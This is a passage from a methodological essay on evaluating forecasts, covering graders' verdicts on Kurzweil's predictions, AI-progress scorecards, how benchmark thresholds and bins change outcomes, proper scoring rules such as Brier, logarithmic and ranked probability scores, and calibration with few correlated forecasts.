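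Outside graders rated Kurzweil's predictions much more harshly than he did. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked two groups of volunteers to rate them as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Luu later graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia, which may not contain the same statements.

| Grader | Statements | Share right |
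|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| Volunteers on the website Youtopia | 171 | 30% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

For the volunteers, "right" means true or weakly true, and the percentages are shares of all their ratings, not of the statements. The nine volunteers made 531 ratings and the Youtopia group made 204. Each volunteer worked through the list in a random order, so they couldn't choose the easy statements. The Youtopia group rated every statement except one, which was left out by mistake. The 12-point gap must therefore come mainly from how the two groups judged the statements.

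Both groups of graders had nearly the same instructions, which *Assessing Kurzweil* sets out. They were to allow Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, and give him no benefit of the doubt where his wording was ambiguous. They were not to penalize trivial predictions, so "Computers will get faster" would count as true.

The lists also differ in length, because Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text into predictions differently. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true. If the parts count as two predictions, half are right. A strict grader who treated them as one prediction would mark it false, and a lenient one might mark it "weakly true". Before recruiting volunteers, Armstrong had graded ten predictions himself and found five true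 to some extent. A reader who graded the same ten, but required every part of a prediction to hold, judged 10% to 20% of them true.

Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also increase the number of errors counted. If three statements depend on a fourth that turns out to be false, one grader may count one mistake and another may count four.

Probabilities would not have removed this problem. If Kurzweil had given intelligent roads 0.5 and conventional local roads 0.95, the two forecasts scored separately would have Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.0025, an average of 0.13. Combined into one prediction, they would have a probability of 0.475, assuming independence, and a score of 0.23. Splitting off an easy statement makes a forecaster look better on the Brier score, just as it does on the hit rate. It helps to fix the list of predictions before the outcomes are known and to compare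 forecasters only on that list.

Much of the remaining disagreement between Kurzweil and his graders comes from how each side read the words and dates in his predictions. He marked as correct a prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and his evidence included a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also defended his prediction of a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, on the grounds that IBM was building such a machine and expected to start it up in 2012.

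Kurzweil explains his leniency about dates with a bet. He bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Kurzweil concedes that he would lose the bet if a computer first passed in 2033, but he says his vision would still have been "essentially correct", since his critics expected a computer to take centuries to pass, if one ever did.

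He has a point, because an error of four years is much smaller than one of centuries, and a single date can't show the difference. But he makes the allowance afterwards and by his own judgement, whereas probabilities for more than one date would have set it in advance. Suppose Kurzweil had given a probability of 0.9 that a computer would pass by 2029 and 0.97 that one would pass by 2035, and Kapor had given 0.05 and 0.1. If a computer first passed in 2033, Kapor would score much better on the first date and Kurzweil on the second, and each would have an average Brier score of 0.41.

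### Graders who disagree

Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) had many more graders. Its 34 volunteers made 3,078 ratings of 105 statements. They chose "true" 12% of the time, "weakly true" 12%, "cannot decide" 10%, "weakly false" 15% and "false" 50%.

Armstrong measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the ratings for each statement, with "true" coded as 1 and "false" as 5. It would be 0 if everyone agreed and 2 if half the graders said "true" and half said "false". The average across statements was 0.97. The graders were unanimous on only five statements, all of them failed predictions.

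By a rough estimate from these figures, disagreement between graders over the same statement accounts for more than two fifths of the variance in the ratings (at least 0.97² = 0.94 out of about 2.1). If only one of these volunteers had graded the list, the marks would have depended heavily on which volunteer it was.

Some of the disagreement among graders came from single words such as "rarely" and "fully". Grades varied most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, on the statement that computation would be everywhere, "so a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue". Graders had to decide how often "rarely" is, and for which students. The second-largest variation was on a claim that electronic devices would have "fully" replaced rotating memories such as hard disks. Armstrong considered it plainly false, but some of the volunteers evidently did not.

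Luu points out that the 12% is the share of ratings that were "true", though people quote it as the share of Kurzweil's predictions that came true. When Luu averaged the ratings for each statement and rounded to the nearest grade, only three of the 105 came out as "true" and 32 as "false".

Luu is right about what the 12% measures, but rounding the average can produce a grade that no grader chose. If 80% of graders call a statement true and 20% call it false, the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Luu also calls the pooled figures meaningless because volunteers could skip statements. That seems too strong for 2019, when the volunteers supplied 86% of all possible ratings. Armstrong also found that leaving out the four people who had skipped around did not change the results when rounded to two significant figures. The 12% is a reasonable estimate of how often a randomly chosen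 volunteer would call a randomly chosen statement true.

Attaching a probability to a prediction doesn't stop graders from disagreeing about whether it came true. A forecast of 0.9 would get a Brier score of 0.01 from a grader who says "true" and 0.81 from one who says "false". This disagreement also makes the probability harder to interpret. A forecaster might be 95% sure how common computers will be in 2019 but expect only 60% of graders to call that "everywhere". The best forecast of the verdict is then about 0.57, which readers could mistake for doubt about how common computers will be. With many graders, an evaluator can at least use the share who said "true" as the outcome instead of forcing a single verdict.

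A number would not have helped with statements that graders could not judge, either. More than 46% of graders chose "cannot decide" for the claim that it would be "fully recognized" by 2019 that the brain has many specialized regions. One reader objected that this was obvious and known long before 1999. Slightly more than 10% of the ratings for the 2009 predictions were undecided. Excluding those raises the score from 42% to 48% for the nine volunteers and from 30% to 34% for the Youtopia group.

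### Scorecards kept before the deadline

Undecided verdicts are even more common when people grade predictions before they fall due. In April 2026 *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) reported on 53 predictions from "AI 2027", a scenario of rapid AI progress published a year earlier. The tracker has six levels:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
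| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker's headline figure is 51%, for the 27 predictions that were confirmed, ahead or on track. Counting only the confirmed ones gives 26%. Leaving out the 22 that were emerging or not yet testable gives 27 out of 31, or 87%. (The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, had graded its predictions for 2025 in February 2026, partly by comparing the pace of progress with the predicted pace.)

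The 51% also includes ten predictions that only look likely to come true, alongside those that already have. Rating a prediction "on track" is itself a forecast, but one with no probability attached. Adding a probability would help the scorekeeper as much as the forecaster, because readers could later score the scorekeeper's judgement too.

A scorecard from mid-2026 covers eight predictions in *Situational Awareness*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. It lists three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The essay therefore scores three out of eight, or three out of four if only the definite grades count. The prediction marked wrong was that open-source AI would fade while secret algorithms gave American companies a lasting advantage. The grader found that open models were only three to six months behind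 the best proprietary ones. A narrower version of the prediction, that the very best models would stay proprietary, was holding up, and grading that version instead would make the score four out of four.

The grader dealt with this ambiguity more carefully than most. The grader explains in the scorecard that the verdict follows the meaning a careful reader would have taken from the essay in 2024, and commits in advance to reversing it if the gap is more than about 18 months for two successive generations of models. This doesn't prove that the broad reading is right, but it stops the grader from switching readings when the news changes.

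Stating probabilities at the outset doesn't prevent disputes over whether a prediction came true. In January 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made ten forecasts about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, giving five easier tasks about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. By August, AI systems had completed two of the 80% tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably do a third, making a simple visual novel. They had not clearly made a short film or completed four of the harder tasks.

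Two verdicts were in doubt. The first was whether AI could organize a child's birthday party, an 80% task. The author used two AI models to help with the grading, and they gave different answers on whether this had probably happened somewhere without being documented. The second was whether AI could write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal, a 20% task. AI had proved new results, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough for publication. The author had mainly meant the mathematics and felt the forecast had been "beaten in spirit".

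If the year had ended that day, these two verdicts would have decided most of the score. The mean Brier score over the ten forecasts would have been 0.10 with a yes for the party and a no for the paper, and 0.22 with the opposite verdicts, close to the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. The probabilities do show how much each dispute matters, which a list of plain predictions could not.

Another way to add detail without probabilities is to give dates. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a long list of predictions on 1 January 2018 and reviewed them every year. Brooks (2023) explains in *Predictions scorecard 2023 January 01* that each prediction has a "by" date, a "no earlier than" date, both, or the label "not in my lifetime", meaning after 2049. He marks accurate predictions green once the answer is known. A "no earlier than 2019" prediction turns green if the event has not happened by the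 end of 2018, even if it never happens. Sceptics can therefore collect green marks just by waiting. Brooks also doesn't state how confident he is in each date.

Brooks dropped the tables in 2026. He explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that few dates were left to check and many technologies had gone in directions nobody expected. Giving those predictions probabilities would not have kept them relevant either.

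### Why readers like hits

One reason scorecards of hits and misses remain popular despite these faults may be that they match how most people judge forecasts. In one experiment, 164 online participants read that one pundit had predicted that Smith would win an election by 9 points and another that Jones would win by 1 point. Smith won by 3. The first pundit was off by 6 points and the second by only 4, but participants rated the first pundit higher, by a little over half a standard deviation.

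The preference depends on what is at stake. In a second experiment, with 443 participants, the forecasts were about a sports match. The preference for the forecaster who had named the leading team was weaker for half-time forecasts, when leading matters less, than for forecasts of the final result.

The researchers tested whether a correct pick is the best sign of skill, using a simulated tournament based on professional forecasts of American football games. Forecasters who had picked the winner were about 4% less likely to pick the next game's winner than those who had come closer to the margin of victory. The difference is small, but it suggests that even readers who care only about who wins should look at the size of past errors.

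Another of the experiments is less convincing. The election result depended on whether it rained, and participants still preferred the pundit who had named the winner. The researchers took this as a sign that people reward luck, but participants were apparently not told whether either pundit had considered the weather forecast, and some may have assumed that the successful one had.

*People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (INFORMS, 2026) describes 16 studies by Berkeley Dietvorst of the University of Chicago on how people judge and make numerical predictions. People's satisfaction dropped sharply between an exactly right prediction and a slightly wrong one, but much less as the error grew further. When they made predictions themselves, they tended to choose the answer most likely to be exactly right, even if another answer had a smaller expected error.

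Marking predictions true, partly true or false gives authors a reason to write bold, dated statements. Suppose an author thinks that AI has a 30% chance of reaching a milestone in 2027, a 20% chance in 2028 and smaller chances in each later year. "2027" is the prediction most likely to be exactly right, even though the author thinks the milestone is more than twice as likely to come later.

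## Cutting a continuous capability into milestones

A prediction of "2027" cuts time in two. Most AI milestones also cut a second scale, such as a test score or a sum of money, and the verdict depends partly on where someone placed that cut. The AI Digest survey for 2025 mostly avoided the second cut. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, explain that 421 people answered it between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. For seven quantities, they forecast the value at the end of 2025 instead of the chance of passing a chosen mark. Epoch AI compared the medians with the results:

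| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
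| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Cutting each scale at the median forecast turns the results into five yeses and two noes. The FrontierMath score of 40.7%, which passed its 40% mark by 0.7 points, gets the same yes as revenue, which was nearly double the forecast. That margin is only two or three problems on a test of several hundred, and the same score would have missed a 41% mark. If repeat runs of the same AI system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2 points, 36% of them would miss the 40% mark and 44% would reach 41%.

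The FrontierMath median was also accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median of those made afterward was about 10 points too high. The median of all the forecasts together was almost exactly right.

### When the verdict depends on the measurement

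Two ways of measuring the same thing can fall on opposite sides of a mark. Each of these milestones has a reasonable threshold, and each could get either verdict:

| Milestone | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches students' 72.4% on OSWorld in 2025 | 72.6% (revised result) | 66.3% (first published result) |
| AI reaches 70% on SWE-bench Verified in 2024 | 71.7% (best of five attempts) | 62% (one attempt) |
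| o3 reaches 20% on FrontierMath | about 24% (OpenAI's test) | 18.7% (Epoch AI's test) |
| Combined AI revenue grows fivefold in 2025 | from $4.7bn (August 2024 figure for OpenAI) | from $6.4bn (end of 2024) |
| 1% of Americans name technology as the top problem | 1% (December 2025 poll) | 0.625% (average over a longer period) |

On OSWorld, the revised score is 0.2 points higher than the students', a difference of less than one of the 361 tasks. The comparison is also uncertain because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks after the students had done them. On SWE-bench Verified, Binksmith and colleagues ruled out the higher score because working programmers can't usually check several attempts against the hidden tests and pick the best.

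The December poll figure comes from Planned Obsolescence, where the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra reviews the forecasts that earned third place in the survey. Cotra notes that the Cybench result is 32 out of 39 because Anthropic left out one of the 40 tasks. The full score would have been 80% or 82.5%, depending on the result of the missing task.

Organizers can settle most such disputes by setting the rules beforehand, but a scorecard should still include the measurements so readers can see how close the result was.

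Other milestones have no agreed position on any scale. The AI Futures Project's "Automated Coder" is the point at which a leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's forecasters used to estimate its date from *time horizons*. An AI system's time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the system completes at a given success rate. The evaluation organization METR publishes these measurements. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

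Cotra gives "full automation" of AI research a 10% chance by the end of 2026. This means that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. Cotra calls this threshold "pretty arbitrary", and a stricter one would have a lower probability.

### Levels of risk set by a developer

Until April 2025, OpenAI sorted its models' dangerous abilities into four levels: low, medium, high and critical. These levels are bins, and the company both drew their boundaries and decided which level each model belonged in. Survey respondents gave a probability that each of four risks would move up a level during 2025:

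| Risk | Change | Median | Verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None | – |

The three medians with a verdict scored slightly worse than constant forecasts of 50% (0.2575 against 0.25), but three cases are too few to show much. A forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right would expect a score of 0.226 on these questions, with a standard deviation of 0.084 if the three risks were independent, so a score of 0.15 or 0.30 would be unremarkable.

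A single verdict can change the score by more than that. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and the new one tracked weapons risks differently, so in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark the weapons question ambiguous. The final verdict was yes. Leaving the question out would have given a mean of 0.14, and a no would have given 0.12. The new framework dropped persuasion, so that question got no verdict. A yes would have made the mean over four questions 0.28, above the 0.25 benchmark, and a no would have made it 0.23, below the benchmark.

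The levels also don't show changes within them. In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, which would have put them in the high category. Until they reached that category, they had the same official level as a model that had only just become a medium risk.

A forecast about such a level is partly a forecast about what the company will report. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents put the weapons risk too low because they expected OpenAI to avoid reporting an increase. A respondent could have judged the models' capabilities correctly but been wrong about what OpenAI would announce, and the Brier score can't distinguish that error from a misjudgment of the capabilities.

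### Scores that take distance into account

Forecasters can keep more of a continuous scale by dividing it into several ranges and giving each a probability. Ordinary scores then ignore the order of the ranges. Suppose that Fay and Gus forecast when AI will reach a milestone, and AI reaches it in 2027:

| | By end of 2027 | 2028–2030 | After 2030 | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Ranked score |
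|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 0.65 |
| Gus | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 1.13 |

The Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors over the three ranges. Fay and Gus get the same score because each put 0.2 on the right range, 0.7 on one wrong range and 0.1 on the other. Their logarithmic scores are also equal, since that score depends only on the probability given to the right range. Yet Fay expected the milestone to come a little later than it did, and Gus expected it much later.

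The ranked probability score, which suits ordered outcomes such as Wittman's five steps, adds up the Brier scores for the end of each range:

Ranked probability score = Σ (Pₖ − Oₖ)²

Pₖ is the probability that AI reaches the milestone by the end of range k, and Oₖ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Fay gave 0.2 for the end of 2027 and 0.9 for the end of 2030, so her score is (0.2 − 1)² + (0.9 − 1)² = 0.65. Gus gave 0.2 and 0.3, for a score of 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13.

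Because the ranked score counts distance, it can favor a forecast that gave the correct range less probability. If the first of three ranges is correct, a forecast of (0.3, 0, 0.7) scores 0.98 and a forecast of (0.2, 0.8, 0) scores 0.64, where lower is better. That ordering is reasonable for a reader who is planning over a decade, but the first forecast would have been more useful to a reader who had to be ready by the end of 2027.

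The ranked score also depends on the boundaries. An evaluator who adds cuts at 2035 and 2040 gives more weight to errors about the distant future. The *continuous ranked probability score* avoids choosing boundaries by adding up the Brier scores at every possible threshold. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* gives an equivalent formula:

Continuous score = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where y is the result, X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast, and E means the average. For a forecaster who gives a single number, the second term is zero and the score is just the distance from the result. The survey's medians, treated this way, score 0.7 points on FrontierMath and 20 on Cybench.

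The formula also rewards a well-judged degree of confidence, which a single threshold can miss. Suppose two forecasters' probabilities for the FrontierMath result follow bell curves centred on 40%, with standard deviations of 5 and 20 points. For a milestone at 40%, both give a 50% chance and get a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. With a result of 40.7%, their continuous scores are 1.2 and 4.7, so the confident forecaster does better. If the result had been 60%, the scores would have been 17.2 and 12.0, and the cautious forecaster would have done better.

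A milestone at 60% would have separated them too, since one would have given it almost no chance and the other 16%. A survey with room for only a few yes-or-no questions should therefore spread its thresholds over the plausible range instead of placing them all near the expected result.

The continuous score still depends on the scale used. The median revenue forecast of $16 billion was $14.4 billion too low. A forecast of $60 billion would have been $29.6 billion too high, about twice the error, although both forecasts are wrong by a factor of about two. Scoring the logarithm of revenue would treat them almost equally.

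### How the number of categories changes a skill score

If one survey uses three ranges and another uses seven, their scores aren't directly comparable. Tippett, Ranganathan and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in seasonal climate forecasts in *Assessing probabilistic predictions of ENSO phase and intensity*, using eight climate models' predictions of Pacific sea temperatures for 1982–2015. The three-category version covered El Niño (warm), La Niña (cool) and neutral conditions. Versions with five and seven categories also separated stronger events from weaker ones.

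They used skill scores, which measure how much a forecast improves on a reference, here the historical frequency of each category. Higher scores are better. In one of their examples, a forecast gives the warmest of five categories a 31% chance, compared with a historical frequency of 16%, and that category occurs. The forecast's ranked skill score is 0.47. Merging the outer two categories at each end, which leaves three categories, raises that score to 0.63 but lowers the logarithmic skill score from 0.67 to 0.58.

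When forecasts are reliable, splitting categories raises the expected logarithmic skill score or leaves it unchanged, because that score measures how much information the forecast adds. The ranked skill score hardly changes and tends to fall slightly. The climate models showed the same pattern. For the eight models combined, going from five categories to seven typically lowered the ranked skill score by about 0.01. Their combined logarithmic skill score improved with extra categories for winter months, which the models predict well, but got worse where the models had little skill, as they often do for late spring and summer. A flat ranked skill score is therefore poor evidence that finer categories are useless.

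The raw logarithmic score can mislead in the opposite direction. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* divides possible doubling times for AI's time horizon into ten ranges. At one point, traders gave 18% to less than 3 months, 18% to 3–3.5 months and 17% to 3.5–4 months. If the answer turns out to be less than 3 months, their logarithmic score will be 1.71. Merging those three ranges would improve it to 0.63 without anyone forecasting better. Measuring the score against a reference forecast that gives each of the ten original ranges 10% removes most of this apparent improvement. The traders beat the reference by 0.59 before the merger and 0.57 after it.

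### Asking for bins or for quantiles

Someone has to choose the edges of the ranges before the forecasts come in, and a bad choice can make the question useless, as with Manifold's very wide top range for FrontierMath. An alternative is to fix the probabilities and ask forecasters for the matching values, called *quantiles*. For example, a forecaster gives one number that the result has a 5% chance of not exceeding, another for 25%, and so on.

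Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, tested bin and quantile formats on 1,147 people recruited online. One question was about the exchange rate between the US dollar and the Russian rouble. In the bin format, participants spread 100% over five ranges, and in the quantile format they gave five values.

Quantiles identified consistently good forecasters better than bins did. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and last forecasting surveys was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for bins. Accuracy in the three middle surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the first and last surveys for quantiles, but only 17% for bins. A simulation suggests this is because bin forecasters of varying skill get similar scores when a result falls where people expect. When it falls far outside, the only perfect scores go to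 poor forecasters who happened to put extreme probabilities on that end of the range.

Consistent scores can also come from misunderstanding the format. Some participants gave quantiles in an impossible order, with a lower value for 75% than for 50%. Someone who misunderstands the format every time will get consistently bad scores, which raises the correlation but is weak evidence of their ability to forecast. Zhu and colleagues also scored the two formats with different rules, which could account for part of the gap. They recommend quantiles for finding talented forecasters but say the question design needs work.

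The AI Digest survey let people add an 80% interval to each forecast, which amounts to giving two more quantiles. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the intervals contained the result, but for revenue only 58% did. Counting intervals this way again reduces each one to a hit or a miss. Upper limits of $30 billion and $10 billion both count as misses, even though the first was almost high enough. A continuous score would distinguish them.

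Quantiles also let readers choose a threshold later. For 2026, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for METR's longest time horizon at a 50% success rate, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Interpolating between these on a logarithmic scale gives about a 62% chance of more than 20 hours. Partway through the year, traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* put the chance of passing 20 hours at 96%.

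### A value by a date, or a date for a value

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduced the 2026 survey, which closed on 25 January. The survey covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and *uplift*, the speed-up that workers get from AI. Progress on several of these measures has been faster than Cotra expected. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that the 24-hour median already looked too low by early March. Cotra also expected the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to be 169 at the end of the year, but Epoch's newsletter put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November.

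Whether an uplift milestone has been met can depend heavily on how uplift is measured. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites an April 2026 survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that AI made them four times as fast at coding. It also cites a METR study that found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because enthusiastic AI users were less likely to take part. A milestone of "twice as fast" would be met according to the survey but not according to the METR study.

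METR's time-horizon test has changed too. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says its forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because a new version of the test showed a faster trend.

A forecaster can also cut a rising curve in two directions, by predicting its height at a fixed date or the date at which it reaches a fixed height. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports both kinds of forecast for METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026:

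| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median date for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The groups nearly agree in the first column and differ by nine years in the second. If growth continued at the rate implied by each group's first answer, the time horizon would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027 for all three groups. So either they expect growth to slow, or people didn't compare their two answers. Asking only about the end of 2026 would have missed the disagreement.

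### Grading by pace

The AI Futures Project's "AI 2027" scenario gave one path for each quantity it covered, without ranges or probabilities. The project's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades the scenario by *pace*, meaning how fast AI progressed relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 is on schedule and 0.5 is half speed. The overall pace of the measurable predictions for 2025 was estimated at about 0.65.

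Simple versions of the calculation divide the predicted time by the actual time, or the actual gain by the predicted gain. When the scenario came out in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In the scenario, the leading companies reached $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached it around October, which took about six months instead of two, so progress was about a third as fast as predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario's scores rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but the actual best score was 74.5%. That was a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace.

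The overall figure depends on how the predictions are grouped. Across the 15 predictions, the mean pace was 75% and the median was 84%. But seven of the 15 were about computing power, which the AI Futures Project considers less central to the pace of AI progress. It therefore combined the predictions within each category before combining the categories, which gave 58% to 66%.

Down-weighting computing power is defensible, but it affects the forecast that the project draws from the result. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same stretch would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it would run from about May 2027 to July 2028. (The project moves its own dates later still, because it expects growth in computing power and staff to slow.)

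The pace a grader calculates can also depend on which version of a prediction they use. METR's time horizon at 80% success grew 1.04 times as fast as a typical path from the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the path on their published graph, which contained an error.

Pace keeps information that a hit or miss would discard, and readers can use it to correct the forecast. If every quantity progressed at 65% of the predicted pace, they could slow the whole scenario down by that factor. But pace, like a hit rate, isn't a probability score, because it doesn't depend on how confident the forecaster was. The scenario's authors have said that it was faster than their median expectation, so a pace below 1 did not in itself surprise them. Errors can also cancel out. If half the predictions ran at 0.5 and half at 1.5, the average would be a perfect 1 even though every prediction was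 wrong.

The same forecasters have given probabilities elsewhere, and those can be scored. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive model-based forecast had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. If 1.7 is right, that forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92 and a logarithmic score of at least 3.2. These scores are very uncertain, because the estimate relies on METR's judgement that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as usual, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3.

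In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI is behind the "AI 2027" scenario in practical work. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than the scenario had projected. Both findings can be true, since one concerns the speed of AI research and the other concerns the length of tasks AI can handle.

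## Measuring calibration when few forecasts have been settled

An evaluator can calculate the pace of progress on a single quantity, but has to group similar forecasts to judge calibration, even when the forecasters gave exact numbers. When few forecasts have been settled, the result depends heavily on luck and on how the evaluator groups them.

### Building a calibration chart

Suppose that Hugo gives ten milestones ten different probabilities:

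| Forecast | 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached? | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

To draw a calibration chart, an evaluator plots the share of milestones that AI reached in each bin against the bin's average forecast. If the two match in every bin, the points lie on a diagonal line. A point below the line means that the forecasts in that bin were too high. Five equal bins hold two of Hugo's forecasts each:

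| Average forecast | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share reached | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Hugo seems to have been too confident at 30% and 70%. Now move the edges by 10 points, so that the cuts fall at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%:

| Average forecast | 5% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share reached | 0% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

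On this chart, his 60% forecasts always come true and his 80% forecasts come true only half the time. With just two bins, he looks almost perfectly calibrated, because AI reached 20% of the milestones he gave an average probability of 25% and 80% of those he gave an average of 75%.

Real records have the same problem. Dimitriadis and colleagues charted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, three times, using nine, ten and eleven equal bins, and the charts looked very different. The ten-bin chart had a sharp spike at about 25%, which came from a bin with very few forecasts.

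### How far chance can move a point

If n independent milestones each have a probability p, the share that AI reaches varies around p with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If each milestone has a 70% chance of being reached, the standard error of the observed success rate is about 14 percentage points with ten milestones and 5 with a hundred. A calibrated forecaster who gives 70% to ten milestones has only a 27% chance of seeing exactly seven reached, and a 30% chance of a result at least 20 points from 70% (five or fewer, or nine or more). An evaluator needs about 170 independent forecasts of 70% to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that the forecast events really happen 60% of the time.

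High probabilities are hard to check too. If a forecaster gives 95% to each of ten milestones and those probabilities are right, there is a 60% chance that all ten will be reached. If the true probabilities are only 85%, there is still a 20% chance. A perfect record on the ten milestones is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster was right to say 95%.

Very large records almost eliminate sampling error. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. If a tenth of them had forecasts near 70%, the standard error for that group would be about 0.14 points, assuming independence. The forecasts generally matched the observed frequencies, but those in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. Good calibration across a whole platform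 therefore does not guarantee good calibration on AI.

### Milestones that depend on the same wave of progress

AI milestones are rarely independent. For example, the benchmark questions in the AI Digest survey all depended on how good the leading models became during 2025.

Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to every milestone on a list. There is a two-thirds chance that progress will be fast, which would give each milestone a 90% chance, and a one-third chance that it will be slow, which would give each a 30% chance. Then 70% is the correct probability for each milestone, since 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7. But if the list is long, AI will reach about 90% or about 30% of the milestones, not 70%, so the forecaster will look either underconfident or very overconfident.

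The general formula for the effective number of independent milestones is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them, here 0.38. Ten milestones then carry as much information about calibration as 2.3 independent ones, and a hundred carry as much as 2.6. The standard error is 30 points with ten milestones and still 29 with a hundred. Adding more milestones from the same year barely helps, whereas forecasts from other years, with their own fast or slow progress, would help a lot.

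The 4,928 sea-temperature forecasts that Stephenson and colleagues used have the same weakness, because neighbouring parts of an ocean tend to warm and cool together.

### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into calibration error, discrimination and uncertainty. For forecasts in bins, his formula is

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/n)(p̄ₖ − fₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/n)(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

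Here nₖ is the number of forecasts in bin k, p̄ₖ is their average, fₖ is the share of the bin's milestones that AI reached, and f is the share of all milestones that it reached. The three terms are the calibration error (how far the points on the chart lie from the diagonal), discrimination (how much fₖ differs between bins) and uncertainty.

The formula is exact only if all the forecasts within each bin are the same. When they differ, the right-hand side also needs the two within-bin terms that Stephenson and colleagues use to measure the cost of grouping:

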